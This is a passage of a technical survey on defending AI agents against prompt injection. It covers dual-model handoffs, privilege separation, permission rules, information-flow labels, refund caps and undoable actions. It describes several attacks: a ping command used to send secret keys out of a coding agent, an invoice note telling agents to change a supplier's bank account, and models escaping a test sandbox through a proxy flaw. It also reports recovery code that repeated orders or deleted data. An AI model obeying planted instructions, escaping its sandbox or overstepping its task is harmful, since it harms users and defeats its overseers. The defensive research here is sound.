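The small gains in the first two rows, three more purchases out of 500 and one more meeting out of 100, are probably noise. The calendar result is good evidence that the restriction can leave performance intact when a task only requires choosing a time. The shopping result is weaker evidence because the score depends on whether the agent finds the right product. WebShop has no reviews, so Jacob and colleagues had GPT-4o write some, and reducing these to two numbers could hardly have lowered the score.

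The number of bugs fixed fell by about a third, from 123 to 81 of 180. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to the loss of the natural-language explanation in real bug reports, which often matters for the repair. The handoff can give the privileged model the problem's location and rough type, but not what the program should have done. If someone reports that dates before 1970 should keep their minus sign, the handoff might become "incorrect conversion between data representations" and a range of lines. The privileged model then has to work out from the code that the sign is missing. The designer could add a list entry for minus signs, but only after learning about the bug.

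### How much an attacker can still choose

An attacker who controls the quarantined model can hand off any value the schema allows. A choice among *k* values carries at most log₂ *k* bits of information, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

The simulated calendar has nine one-hour slots a day for seven days, or 63 slots in total. Choosing one conveys at most log₂ 63, or about 6 bits. A single character, chosen from the 95 on an ordinary keyboard, conveys up to 6.6 bits. An attacker who controls the choice of slot can therefore pass along less information than one character can hold, which is far too little for an instruction.

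The actual handoff can carry more information because the quarantined model returns a list and sets its length. An ordered list of five slots carries about 30 bits, and each further email in the negotiation lets the attacker send another list. The bug-fixing handoff can carry even more. In a project with 2,000 files of up to 1,000 lines each, a single suspicious place takes 11 bits for the file, 3 for the role and 20 for the two line numbers, or 34 in total.

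Private data can also leak this way. If the quarantined model has read a secret and the attacker can see which action follows from its answer, each answer can reveal up to log₂ *k* bits of the secret. Dongol proves that this leak exists when a plan branches on the quarantined model's answer, even in a system that labels its values. The calendar agent avoids this leak because its quarantined model reads only the email thread, which the other person has already seen.

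A count of bits shows how many outcomes the attacker can choose between. It does not show how bad they are, and one bit is enough to approve a payment. The practical advantage of a small handoff is that a designer can go through the possible outcomes and decide whether each is tolerable. A hijacked calendar reader could still do the following:

- It can report times that the other person never offered. The privileged model still checks the user's calendar, so it should not double-book, but the user may turn up to a meeting alone.
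- It can report no times at all, or new ones in every round, so that the meeting never happens.
- It can find out when the user is free. Each reply proposes times that would suit the user, and an attacker who keeps turning them down will learn more and more of the week. Jacob and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if a marker phrase from a private event description appeared in an outgoing email, so their test would have missed this. An honest negotiation reveals some of the same information.
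- It can write anything it likes in the description of the meeting, such as a false address or a link to a fake login page. The description is an opaque variable that goes straight into the calendar, so the limit of 6 bits does not apply to it.

The first three do not require an injection, since a correspondent who lies about being free on Friday can cause much the same trouble. The description is more serious because it stays in the calendar, which the privileged model can read. If a later request loads the descriptions of existing events, the attacker's text reaches the privileged model directly and the separation fails. Jacob and colleagues scored each email thread separately, so their experiment would not have shown this. Dongol excludes the case from the proofs by assumption, noting that a calendar that accepts outsiders' invitations is not a trusted source. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues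 suggest letting a booking assistant look up free slots but not read event descriptions.

### Separate models or structured messages

A system that separates its models usually also restricts the format of what they exchange, which makes it hard to tell how much each measure contributes. Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, tested the two measures separately on OpenClaw, an open-source platform for agents. Their agent summarises emails and can send them, and the attacks are attempts to make it send an email the user did not ask for.

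In the isolated version, a reader can only store a summary, and an actor can send email but sees only what the reader stored. In the structured version, the summary has to be in JSON, a standard format of named fields, here for the sender, the subject, a summary of the body and any action items. The researchers ran the same 649 attacks against each arrangement:

| Arrangement | Successful attacks | Success rate |
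|---|---|---|
| One agent, JSON summary | 92 | 14.18% |
| Two agents, free-form summary | 2 | 0.31% |
| Two agents, JSON summary | 0 | 0% |

Isolation provided most of the protection. The difference between two successes and none is too small to show that the format helped. The format was also much looser than a typed handoff, because the body summary was free text. In the full system, 63.7% of the injections left traces in the summaries that the reader passed on.

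The choice of attacks makes all three rates hard to generalise. Cheng and Tsao began with 22,899 different messages from an earlier public contest and kept the 649 that succeeded against a single undefended agent running on GPT-5 mini. A model's answers vary from run to run, so some of these attacks would probably have failed on a second attempt even without a defence, and the study reports no second run of the undefended agent. More importantly, contestants wrote them to fool one agent that both reads and sends. An attack on two agents would first try to make the reader copy a message word for word into its summary for the actor to obey. Cheng and Tsao did not test such attacks, and Willison had warned in 2023 that passing one model's text to another can also pass on the injection.

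### Short hints in place of typed values

*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by several of the same researchers, tries to recover the context that bug fixing had lost. The Explore Agent reads the bug report and everything the other agent has done so far, but its commands never run. The Safe Agent can run commands and change the code but cannot read the report. At each step, the Explore Agent may send it a hint in ordinary language of up to 100 characters, such as "Dates before 1970 should keep their minus sign". Hints can be this short because the Explore Agent knows what the Safe Agent has already found and needs to send only what is missing. A separate detector blocks hints that look like injections, and the Safe Agent's prompt warns it to treat the rest as background information.

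On 232 bugs from the same benchmark, again with GPT-5.2, the undefended agent fixed 61.2% and fell for 97.0% of attacks. With strict separation and no messages, the agent fixed nothing. Twin Agent fixed 62.5%, and none of the ordinary attacks succeeded. Jacob and colleagues used a different selection of bugs, so the comparison with their 45.0% is only approximate, but the hints seem to have recovered everything the typed handoff lost. Results on AgentDojo, with hints of up to 200 characters and a different model, were more mixed. Attack success fell from 41.5% to 0.1% and overall utility held up, but the agent completed only 66.7% of the Slack tasks, down from 90.5%.

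However, Hu and colleagues offer no formal guarantee for this protection. A hint of 100 characters can carry more than 650 bits, and the Explore Agent can send one at every step. They rely on their observation that successful attacks on the strongest recent models tend to be long, and so expect that a short message that also has to get past the detector will rarely work.

They also tested the copying attack that the OpenClaw study left out. An attacking model refined each malicious hint over up to 100 rounds, and the researchers then added text to the bug reports telling the Explore Agent to pass the hint on, which it did every time. In tests of a single step, the Safe Agent never followed the hint. Over complete tasks, it carried out the malicious action in 11 of 232 cases (4.7%). The attack never worked when the researchers reran those 11 cases five times each, so success seems to have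 depended largely on luck. An attacker who can file unlimited bug reports could therefore still succeed by trying repeatedly. Twin Agent costs about twice as much to run as the undefended agent.

When an agent fixes bugs, a person will normally review the change, so a failure rate of a few percent under a determined attack may be acceptable to keep the agent useful. That rate would not be worth accepting for the shop's refund tool, which needs only a few details about each complaint and can get them from a typed handoff.

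### False values of the right type

A value can fit the schema and still be wrong. In the three case studies, the attackers all asked for something the handoff could not express, such as a new file or a copy of the calendar, but an attacker who knew the schema would ask for something it allows. A malicious review could instruct the quarantined model to return 0 for support and 10 for relevance, although the median limits the effect of any one review. An attacker could write a bug report that directs the agent to a working login check and labels it "incorrect conditional logic or predicate", hoping that the privileged model would break the check while trying to fix it. Because the judge also reads the report, the attacker might even get it to choose the most damaging of the three plans. At the shop, a hijacked reader could enter "arrived broken" and report a photo that does not exist.

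Jacob and colleagues' threat model excludes attempts to mislead the agent with false information because, they argue, these leave its task unchanged. So their attack success rates of zero do not cover such attempts. They call this deception arguably distinct from prompt injection, but accept that a misleading handoff can still harm the agent's work.

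## Permissions and data-flow rules that limit a hijacked agent

A hijacked reader at the shop can falsely report that a vase arrived broken, and a typed handoff will carry the report to the model that issues refunds. The shop's loss then depends on how much the refund tool can pay, to whom, and how often. Limits on these follow another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, least privilege, under which a program has only the authority it needs for its job. An agent's authority consists of the tools it can call, the arguments it can give them, the money it can spend, and the files and network addresses it can reach.

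A list of permitted tools is rarely enough. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper, describes an attack on Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The agent needed human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but not for `ping`, which checks whether another computer responds. Instructions hidden in a code file got the agent to read secret keys and put them in the address it pinged, and looking up that address sent the keys to the attacker's server. Allowing `ping` only for a few named computers would have prevented this.

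The paper also explains why an agent's permissions have to change from task to task. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and the user can agree to them at installation. An agent does whatever the user asks for in ordinary language, and some details may emerge only during the task. A fixed set of permissions that covered every possible request would give the agent far more access than any single request needs.

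These limits have to be enforced outside the model, in the harness or beneath it, so that a hijacked model cannot ignore them. The code that enforces them then becomes a target. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) describes how OpenAI models escaped from a test environment in July 2026. Their only way out was a proxy that fetched software packages for them, and they escaped through a flaw in it.

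### A rule for every tool call

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system that checks each tool call against a list of rules. In their main example, a user whose Slack name is alice asks an agent to do whatever an email titled "TODOs for the week" says. The email asks for a summary of the user's recent emails, posted to the user's Slack. By the time the agent posts the summary, one of the rules is:

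`allow send_slack_msg when to == "alice"`

A rule can also compare numbers, match patterns in text or forbid a call outright. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. When the agent tries to follow it, Progent blocks the call, because no rule mentions the tool for sending email and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. By default, the agent receives an error message with a suggestion to try something else, and goes on to post the summary. The user may never learn of the attack, although a rule can instead stop the agent or ask the user.

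A language model writes the first rules from the user's request, before the agent has read anything untrusted. These rules allow only a search for the to-do email. After the agent has read it, the model proposes adding the tools for reading email and posting to Slack, and after the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, it proposes restricting the recipient. Because these proposals depend on what the agent reads, an attacker can influence them. Progent therefore passes each one to a solver, a program that works out exactly whether the new rules permit any call that the old ones did not. A change that permits no new calls takes effect at once, and any other change needs approval.

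On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the rule-writer, attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0% with little change in utility. On ASB, another injection benchmark, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. These figures are little evidence of how well the solver works, because Shi and colleagues had the system approve every expansion automatically, to represent a careless user. The solver's check therefore could not block anything, and the result depended on the rule-writing model not being fooled. Keeping the first set of rules throughout gave an attack success rate of 2.5% on AgentDojo, and having a person review the rules gave 0%. Only 6% of the updates needed approval, so the reviewer's workload would be small.

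The reviewer still has to recognise a bad expansion. In the Slack example, the genuine request for more tools and the malicious one both arrive in emails. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats this as an open research problem, because a correctly enforced policy may still not match what the user wanted.

### Refund limits in numbers

Progent's rules check the arguments of one call at a time. Such a rule can block a $500 refund but not the eleventh $50 refund, so a spending limit also needs a running total, which the harness or the refund tool has to keep.

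Suppose the shop lets the agent refund at most $100 to any one customer in 30 days. An attacker with one account can then take $100 in that time, even with complete control of the model. An attacker with *n* accounts can take $100 × *n*, and the customer cap puts no limit on *n*. A second cap, of $2,000 a day on all the agent's refunds together, does limit the total. Over *d* days, up to 30, the largest possible loss in dollars is:

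L = min(100 × *n*, 2,000 × *d*)

| Attacker's accounts | First day, customer cap only | First day, both caps | 30 days, both caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| 20 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| 200 | $20,000 | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| 1,000 | $100,000 | $2,000 | $60,000 |

An attacker with 200 accounts can still take the same amount under the daily cap, but it takes ten days. This helps if somebody looks at the refunds during that time. The cap also lets the attacker use up the day's allowance early in the morning with 20 accounts, so every honest customer after that has to wait for a member of staff.

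If the tool can refund only the price of an order, and only to the card that paid for it, the attacker first has to buy $100 worth of goods with each account. For 200 accounts, this ties up $20,000 and leaves a trail of card numbers and delivery addresses. The figures in the table stay the same, because the attacker gets the money back and keeps the goods.

All of this depends on the harness knowing which customer it is dealing with. If the model fills in the customer's number, a hijacked model can enter a different one each time and use up the whole daily allowance in a single conversation. The harness should take the number from the customer's login instead. Alhindi applies the same principle to agents that share tools. The operating system labels every call with the calling agent's ID number, which the agent cannot change, and the tool never takes a name from the request itself.

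### How many attacks least privilege stops

Alhindi built this system on seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Mathematical proofs show that, in certain configurations of seL4, a program can change only what it has authority over. The prototype ran in an emulator, in a configuration the proofs do not cover. Alhindi tested it on 249 attack cases from AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks, with GPT-4o mini as the agent. For each task, the agent could call only the functions that the benchmark's own solution uses.

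Attack success fell from 48% to 7%. The fooled model tried 2,095 calls to functions it had no access to, and the kernel refused them all. Alhindi then replaced the model with a script that makes every call the attacker needs. The script succeeded in 248 cases when all functions were available. With the restricted set, the kernel stopped 181 of these (73%), and the other 67 still succeeded.

The 27% figure is the relevant one for a designer who assumes that the model is already compromised. The 7% is lower partly because GPT-4o mini did not always carry out injections when it could have. In both tests, every successful attack used only functions that the user's task needed. About half of the successful attacks on GPT-4o mini paid the attacker through the function for sending money, which the agent needed to pay a bill.

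The restriction may also have made the agent less useful. Without attacks, the agent completed 58% of tasks with the restriction and 68% without it. The difference is not statistically significant, but with only 37 tasks, a real loss of that size could easily go undetected. Permissions copied from the benchmark's solutions are also a best case, as Alhindi points out, because someone who grants permissions before knowing the task would probably grant more.

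*Bounded Agents* (2026) reports a similar worst-case test on all four of AgentDojo's task suites, with the malicious calls inserted directly. Attacks succeeded in only 18 of 609 runs (3.0%), and no attempt to send data out succeeded. Better rules probably don't explain the whole gap between 3% and 27%, since the two tests used different cases and some of the inserted attacks in *Bounded Agents* failed even without a defence.

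### Labels that follow the data

A permission to send money covers a recipient named in a stranger's email as well as one the user named. Information-flow control distinguishes the two by attaching labels to data and carrying them along as the agent works. The FIDES system, which Microsoft researchers present in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, uses two labels. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, depending on whether an attacker could have written it. A confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data.

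When the agent combines data, the result takes the stricter label. Anything made from trusted and untrusted text is untrusted. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one report, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read another, only Ben and Chloe may read a summary of both. FIDES does not track which parts of the input a model used, so everything the model writes takes the combined label of everything it has read.

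The harness checks the labels before each tool call. It allows a call with real consequences only if the decision to make it is based entirely on trusted data. It allows a call that sends information out only if every recipient has permission to read that information. The confidentiality check alone would not stop an injection, but it would limit the effect. An attacker might get the agent to send the summary to Ben at the wrong moment, but not to an address outside the list.

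In an ordinary agent, the integrity check would block every consequential action after the agent read its first email from a stranger. FIDES avoids this by putting data in opaque variables, as the dual-model pattern does, but it hides only data that would make the model's context less trusted or more secret. Each argument of a tool call also keeps its own label, so a rule for sending messages can require a trusted recipient and still allow untrusted text in the message.

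The formal guarantee covers direct flows, in which secret data itself ends up somewhere it should not. It does not cover the leak that Dongol proved, in which an observer learns part of a secret from the agent's action. Costa and colleagues deliberately excluded such leaks because preventing them would mean forbidding almost any outwardly visible action after the agent read secret data.

The content can still be wrong, as in the plain dual-model pattern. For instance, an email could cause the quarantined model to write an empty summary. A stricter policy could require every argument to be trusted, but then the agent could not send a summary of outside email.

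In the tests on AgentDojo, no attack got past the checks. The benchmark's scoring recorded three successes, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and judged that they were not real. However, the researchers used the benchmark's attacks to set the labels, marking a field as untrusted if at least one attack used it. A designer outside a benchmark has no such list of attacks, and an attacker could use any field wrongly marked as trusted.

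The table shows the share of tasks that agents running on GPT-4o completed without attacks:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Average utility across the four suites fell from 84% to 50%. Some of the loss came from GPT-4o's mistakes, such as confusing variable names. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, and current models would presumably do better. But a better model still won't complete tasks that the rules forbid, such as the many banking tasks that tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

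Hiding data can also make an agent act on less evidence. In one banking task, the agent was supposed to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. The transaction descriptions were hidden because they were untrusted, so the model relied on the amounts and dates, decided that a large payment looked suspicious, and changed the password. The check allowed this because the model had read only trusted data.

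Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, report that on the banking tasks, policy checks also halve the utility of CaMeL, Google DeepMind's system for labelling values. Their own agent, with its checks always on, did about as well as CaMeL did with its checks off, and attacks on it succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs. Some of the lost utility therefore seems to come from the design of particular systems rather than from labelling itself.

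### Label creep

A model's output takes the labels of everything the model has read, so labels tend to spread. If an agent reads one outside email early in a session, a note it writes an hour later counts as untrusted even if nothing in the note came from the email. This is called label creep, and it causes a strict policy to block actions that no attacker has influenced.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, try to remove the unnecessary labels by estimating which inputs a model actually used. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, information moves from one position in the text to another only through an operation called attention. If an input received no attention, directly or through other positions, a small change to it could not have changed the output. In practice every input receives a little attention, and a model may attend to text that it does not use.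 Xu and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on labelled examples to distinguish the inputs a model used from those it only attended to. They set its threshold so that, on average, it wrongly discards at most a chosen share of the real dependencies.

They tested the method on recorded tool calls from an AgentDojo agent under attack, with the share set at 5%. The method removed half of the unnecessary labels. With the remaining labels, an integrity rule like the one in FIDES still blocked all 34 calls that carried out an attack.

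Blocking 34 out of 34 is encouraging, but is consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 8%. The 5% limit is also an average over calls similar to those in the training and calibration data, and an attacker can look for text that influences the model without appearing to. Discarding labels this way replaces a fixed rule with a probabilistic one. It should also let the system complete more tasks, though replaying recorded calls cannot show how many more.

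### Choosing the actions before reading

A label check can stop an agent halfway through its work, too late to save the task. Several of the design patterns that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues collected avoid this by fixing the agent's allowed actions before it reads anything untrusted.

The action-selector pattern is the strictest. The model turns a request into one choice from a fixed list and never sees the result. A shop's chatbot might give a customer a link to their last order or direct them to the page for changing a password. An attacker can only get the model to choose a different item from the list. But if the list includes refunds, someone who lies to the chatbot can still get one, so the pattern does not replace the caps.

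In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model writes a list of tool calls from the user's request alone, and text it reads later cannot add calls. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. The plan is to read the calendar and then email the schedule to John Doe's address. Malicious text in a calendar entry cannot add a step or change the address, but it can rewrite the whole email. The code-then-execute pattern replaces the list with a short program, which can do more but has the same weakness.

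Sometimes the hostile text is in the request itself. For example, a customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add an instruction to give a large discount. Under the context-minimisation pattern, the model first turns the request into a database search. The system then deletes the customer's message, so the model writes its reply from the search results alone.

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) combines a fixed plan with labels and extends both to agents that remember earlier requests. On Monday, for example, an agent stores a supplier's invoice in which an attacker has changed the bank account. On Tuesday, the user asks it to pay yesterday's invoice. The planning model sees only a description of the stored invoice, so instructions inside the invoice cannot affect the plan. The account number keeps its untrusted label, and the system rejects a plan that would pay money to it.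 SPA does not let the planning model try again after a rejection, because repeated attempts could eventually produce an unsafe plan that passes.

No attack succeeded on AgentDojo, and 0.2% succeeded on a version with several requests in a row. But the label checks cut utility from 53.0% to 29.0% on the original benchmark and from 62.5% to 35.3% on the longer version. Girrens and Wang attribute the drop mainly to plans that use outside data in actions that require trusted data, as many legitimate tasks do. If the supplier's genuine account number appeared only in the invoice, SPA would block that payment too.

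### The Rule of Two

Meta's Agents Rule of Two is a simpler guide for deciding what to give an agent. As Alhindi summarises it, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- It reads untrusted input.
- It can reach private data.
- It can change something or send something out.

An agent with all three can receive an attacker's instructions, find something valuable and act on it.

Checking agents against the rule one at a time can miss a danger that arises when they work together. Alhindi built a team of five agents to pay a small firm's suppliers. No single agent had all three properties, but the one that read suppliers' email passed text to others that could see private records and make changes. A program that traced every route text could take found that four of the five agents broke the rule when the team was considered as a whole.

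Alhindi then emailed the team a genuine invoice from a supplier's usual address, with a note telling any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank account. In 23 of 40 runs the note reached the coordinating agent, which manages the list of accounts, and in 7 of those runs the agent made the change. No money went to the attacker, because the team had already approved each invoice with the old account. But the next payment to that supplier would have gone to the new account, and the user would have seen no sign of this in the finished task.

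One objection to the rule is that many useful tasks need all three properties. The shop's refund agent, for example, reads messages from strangers, looks up their orders and pays out money. It could not do its job without all three.

One reply is that the job often needs less than it seems to. In Alhindi's team of agents, a simple program with no language model replaced the agent that read email. The program extracts the invoice number, order number, total and supplier, and discards everything else. After this change, the note reached no agent in 40 runs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues extend this argument. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language models can offer reliable guarantees, and suggest asking which narrower agents can be both useful and safe.

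This reply works for invoices because the agent needs only a few fixed fields. It does not work when the agent needs the text itself, for instance to answer a complaint or fix a bug from someone's description. Alhindi accepts this and suggests that the designer then remove the private data or the power to act, but the objection was that the task cannot do without them. For such tasks, how much the agent can do matters more than whether it can act at all. The rule treats the power to refund up to $100 to the original card the same as the power to transfer any sum to any account, but the shop can tolerate a hijacked agent only if it has just the first power.

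### Attacks that stay within the rules

Rules about tools, arguments and data cannot stop an attack that does only what the task permits. Shi and colleagues exclude such attacks from Progent's scope, giving the example of a seller who tricks a shopping agent into preferring their product among several valid ones. *APEX* (2026), which describes another system for checking actions before they take effect, treats them as a separate class. A user may authorise an agent to reply to an email based on the conversation so far, and an attacker who wrote part of that conversation can determine what the reply says. The user asked for both the action and its source of information. *APEX* calls this a gap in the user's own authorisation and leaves it to task-specific safety rules.

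The distinction is hardest to draw when the user has told the agent to follow someone else's document. *SIEVE* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests a defence on AgentLure, a benchmark in which the agent has to read material to find out which action to take. SIEVE first uses the user's request to list the steps and values it expects. If an action matches them exactly, ordinary code lets it through. Otherwise, a language model judges whether the action is necessary for the task, and the system combines that judgement with other scores to decide whether to approve the action, block it or ask the user.

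The attack success rate fell from 33.1% to 5.94% (19 of 320 attacks), and the agent completed 97.5% of tasks without attacks. IPIGuard, a stricter defence that holds the agent to a plan made in advance, let through 2.81% of attacks, but the agent completed only 42.5% of tasks.

Liang and colleagues examined all 19 successful attacks. In each, the user had asked the agent to carry out a task described in an outside source, such as an email or a calendar event, and the attacker had replaced the entire description. In one case, the user told the agent to follow the action item in an event called "Introductory Meeting". The attacker had replaced it with an instruction to share a budget file with someone outside the organisation and give them edit access. The agent tried to do so, and the model that judges unexpected actions approved.

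SIEVE could not observe anything that distinguished this instruction from a genuine one. Liang and colleagues note that even the user might not know which version was real, and conclude that the system needs evidence from elsewhere, such as an authenticated copy of the original event. A strict integrity rule like the one in FIDES would have blocked the sharing, but also any genuine action item in the same event.

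A fixed rule against sharing budget files outside the organisation would have stopped this attack without anyone having to work out which version was genuine. Progent supports rules like this, which apply to every task and which task-specific rules cannot override. But somebody has to think of the rule beforehand, and it will sometimes block a file the user wanted to share. Without the rule, the outcome depends on whether the user notices and withdraws access before the outsider copies or changes the file.

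## Undoing and delaying what an agent does

If an agent gives an outsider access to a budget file, withdrawing that access may come too late because the outsider may already have read the file. If the agent overwrites the file instead, a backup would restore it. A designer who expects some attacks to succeed can therefore give the agent more freedom where people could repair the damage than where it would be permanent.

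### Restoring, compensating and holding back

Restoring means putting back an earlier state. If the shop's agent overwrites a customer's delivery instructions, the harness can copy back a saved version. This works for data the shop controls. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026), an overview of agent systems, distinguishes internal state, which a system can reconstruct, from external effects, which need compensation.

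Compensating means taking a new action that offsets the old one. If the agent charges a customer twice, the shop refunds one payment. The customer's bank statement still shows both charges, and the customer may have paid an overdraft fee before the refund.

An agent's action can be delayed so that there is nothing to undo if someone objects in time. A refund, for example, can wait in a queue where staff can delete it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes a system called Cordon that collects an agent's outgoing actions in an outbox and checks them together before releasing any. Delaying an action is awkward when the agent needs the result to continue. For example, it can't enter a hotel's confirmation number on a visa form while the booking is still in the queue.

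### Five classes of action

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five reversibility classes and suggests a policy for each. The last column of the table applies the paper's criteria to ten common actions.

| Class | Criterion | Suggested policy | Common actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act | Look up an order; search the user's calendar |
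| R1, restorable | The agent can put back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify | Edit a private document after saving a copy; mark an email as read |
| R2, compensable | A further action gives an acceptable result at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance | Book a hotel room with a fixed cancellation fee; order goods that the seller takes back for a set charge |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Change a password; transfer money to a new bank account |
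| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or compensate for the effect | Never act alone | Email a document to an outsider; delete the only copy of a file |

An action can be undone exactly only if the system recorded the whole earlier state, the agent already has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. Sharing the budget file fails the last condition, so it belongs in R4 even though the user can withdraw access later.

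The class also depends on the circumstances. Deleting a file is R4 if no other copy exists and R1 if the harness first moves a copy to safe storage. A bank transfer is R3 while the bank may still be able to recall it, and in practice becomes R4 once a thief has withdrawn the money. Any tool the classifier does not recognise counts as R4.

A class describes how well someone can undo an action, not how much harm the action does in the meantime. Marking an email as read is R1, but the user in the competition scenario still misses the contract deadline.

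Waghmare and Sufi assigned draft classes to 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software. Most of the tools (333) only read data. Of the 203 that change something, 115 were classed as R4 and only 31 as R1, so by these labels, few of the tools that change something have an undo command.

The labels are unreliable. Sufi reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed, and only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft. The disagreement was worst for R1, the restorable class. All 31 tools with that label were in the sample, and the review moved 30 of them to a higher class. R1 is the only class in which the policy lets an agent change things without asking, so mistakes there matter most. Much of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who might see a change and who would have to reverse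 it. A designer can settle those questions for a particular shop but not for a tool in general.

Even a correct restoration can erase work done after the agent's edit, and the longer a bad edit goes unnoticed, the more of that work there is to lose. In one set of tests, an agent edited a file, someone else then edited it, and the harness restored the version from before the agent's edit. This erased the other person's work all eight times. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy with the agent's version and the current one, removed only the agent's edit when the two changes were in separate paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

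A stricter policy is to block any action that can't be undone well enough. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) does this with a handwritten list of which tool reverses which. An exact reversal scores up to 1, a compensation loses part of its score for what it can't recover, such as a cancellation fee, and an irreversible action scores 0. A sequence of actions gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the system blocks anything below 0.80. For example, if a cancellation fee carries a loss of 0.3, the booking scores at most 0.7, so the system blocks it.

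On simulated airline bookings, this raised the average task score of four weaker models by 0.11 to 0.18 but lowered it for two stronger ones. On retail tasks, the score of one of the stronger models fell from 0.455 to 0.213. Task scores don't measure prevented harm, and the gains on airline bookings may come partly from weak agents doing less. The losses are easier to interpret, since a capable agent often has a good reason to take an action it can't undo.

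### A booking with compensating steps

Many tasks involve actions at several companies, and no company can restore another's records. Database researchers have a method for this called a saga, which Kang and colleagues trace to a 1987 paper by Garcia-Molina and Salem. The designer splits the task into steps and pairs each with a compensating step. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating steps for the completed steps in reverse order.

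Suppose an agent arranges a trip to a workshop:

| Step | Price | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Book the flight | $400 | Cancel it for a $50 fee |
| 2. Book the hotel | $300 | Cancel it free of charge until 6 p.m. |
| 3. Buy the workshop ticket | $200 | None |

If the workshop is sold out, the harness cancels the hotel and then the flight. The user has no trip and has lost $50, which is a small and known loss. The step without a compensation should come last, because if the agent had bought the workshop ticket first and then found every hotel full, the user would have lost $200 as well. Order also matters for the traveller whose agent cancelled one hotel before the harness blocked the booking at another. A saga would try to rebook the old room, but someone else may have taken it. Booking the new room before cancelling the old one avoids this problem.

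A compensation can also fail. If the hotel's website doesn't respond when the harness tries to cancel, the hotel may or may not have received the request, so the harness can't assume that the room is still booked. Wang and colleagues say it is safe to retry when there is evidence that the first request did not go through, when the request has the same effect whether it is sent once or twice, or when the service recognises duplicates. Repeating a cancellation is normally harmless, but repeating a refund could pay the customer twice.

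If the website is still down at 6 p.m., the user owes the hotel $300. The harness can still cancel the flight, but it can't cancel the hotel booking automatically. It has to record that the hotel is unresolved and tell a person, who can phone the hotel. Without that message, the failed compensation becomes a silent wrong answer, because the user believes the whole trip is cancelled.

If the model decides which compensations to run, an attacker who controls it can skip them, or cancel a trip that had no problem. The harness can instead keep its own log of completed steps and run the compensations from that. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Leymann and colleagues, 2026) adds log-based recovery to existing agents without changing their code. It reports that on complex problems this is 1.5 to 8 times better, or more, in both time and tokens than having a language model work out the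 recovery.

Leaving recovery to the model is risky even without an attacker. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) studied agents that write short programs to operate simulated apps, including a shopping app. Sometimes a program crashes after some of its changes have taken effect, and the agent rewrites it and continues. In 30 of 143 such cases, the recovery did something the task did not allow, which gives an estimate of about 25% for the whole collection of runs (95% interval from 16% to 34%). In all 30, the damage remained at the end.

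Two thirds of the harmful recoveries repeated an action, such as placing an order. The rest deleted the user's data or made a new mistake, such as emptying a shopping cart the user had filled before the agent started. A monitor for repeated calls detected 75% of the duplications in the wider sample but only 41% of all the harm. Compensation would cover more kinds of damage, but it requires a reliable record of which changes took effect, which an error message from a crashed program doesn't provide.

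### Rolling back a whole attempt

When one operator controls everything an agent touches, a system can undo a whole series of the agent's actions at once. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) does this for agents that repair cloud services. Before each repair attempt, it records the current state and calculates a severity score, a weighted sum of the active alerts, the broken service guarantees and the machines out of action. The agent may then run up to 20 commands. If the score is no higher afterwards, the changes stay. If it is higher, or the service has crashed, an undo program reverses the recorded changes one by one, starting with the most recent.

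In one example, an upgrade raises the severity from 15 to 22 while parts of the service are down, then lowers it to 11, so the system keeps the upgrade. A faulty upgrade raises the severity from 15 to 24 and then to 30, so the system undoes it, returning the severity to 15. The system allows a temporary rise because many repairs briefly make things worse. It permits only commands that it knows how to reverse, so it refuses some destructive commands and changes others. For example, when the agent asks to delete a file, the system moves the file to a backup volume.

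On 13 repair problems, with GPT-4o as the model, the researchers compared three versions:

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 (15.4%) |
| Repeated attempts without undo | 3 (23.1%) |
| Repeated attempts with undo | 9 (69.2%) |

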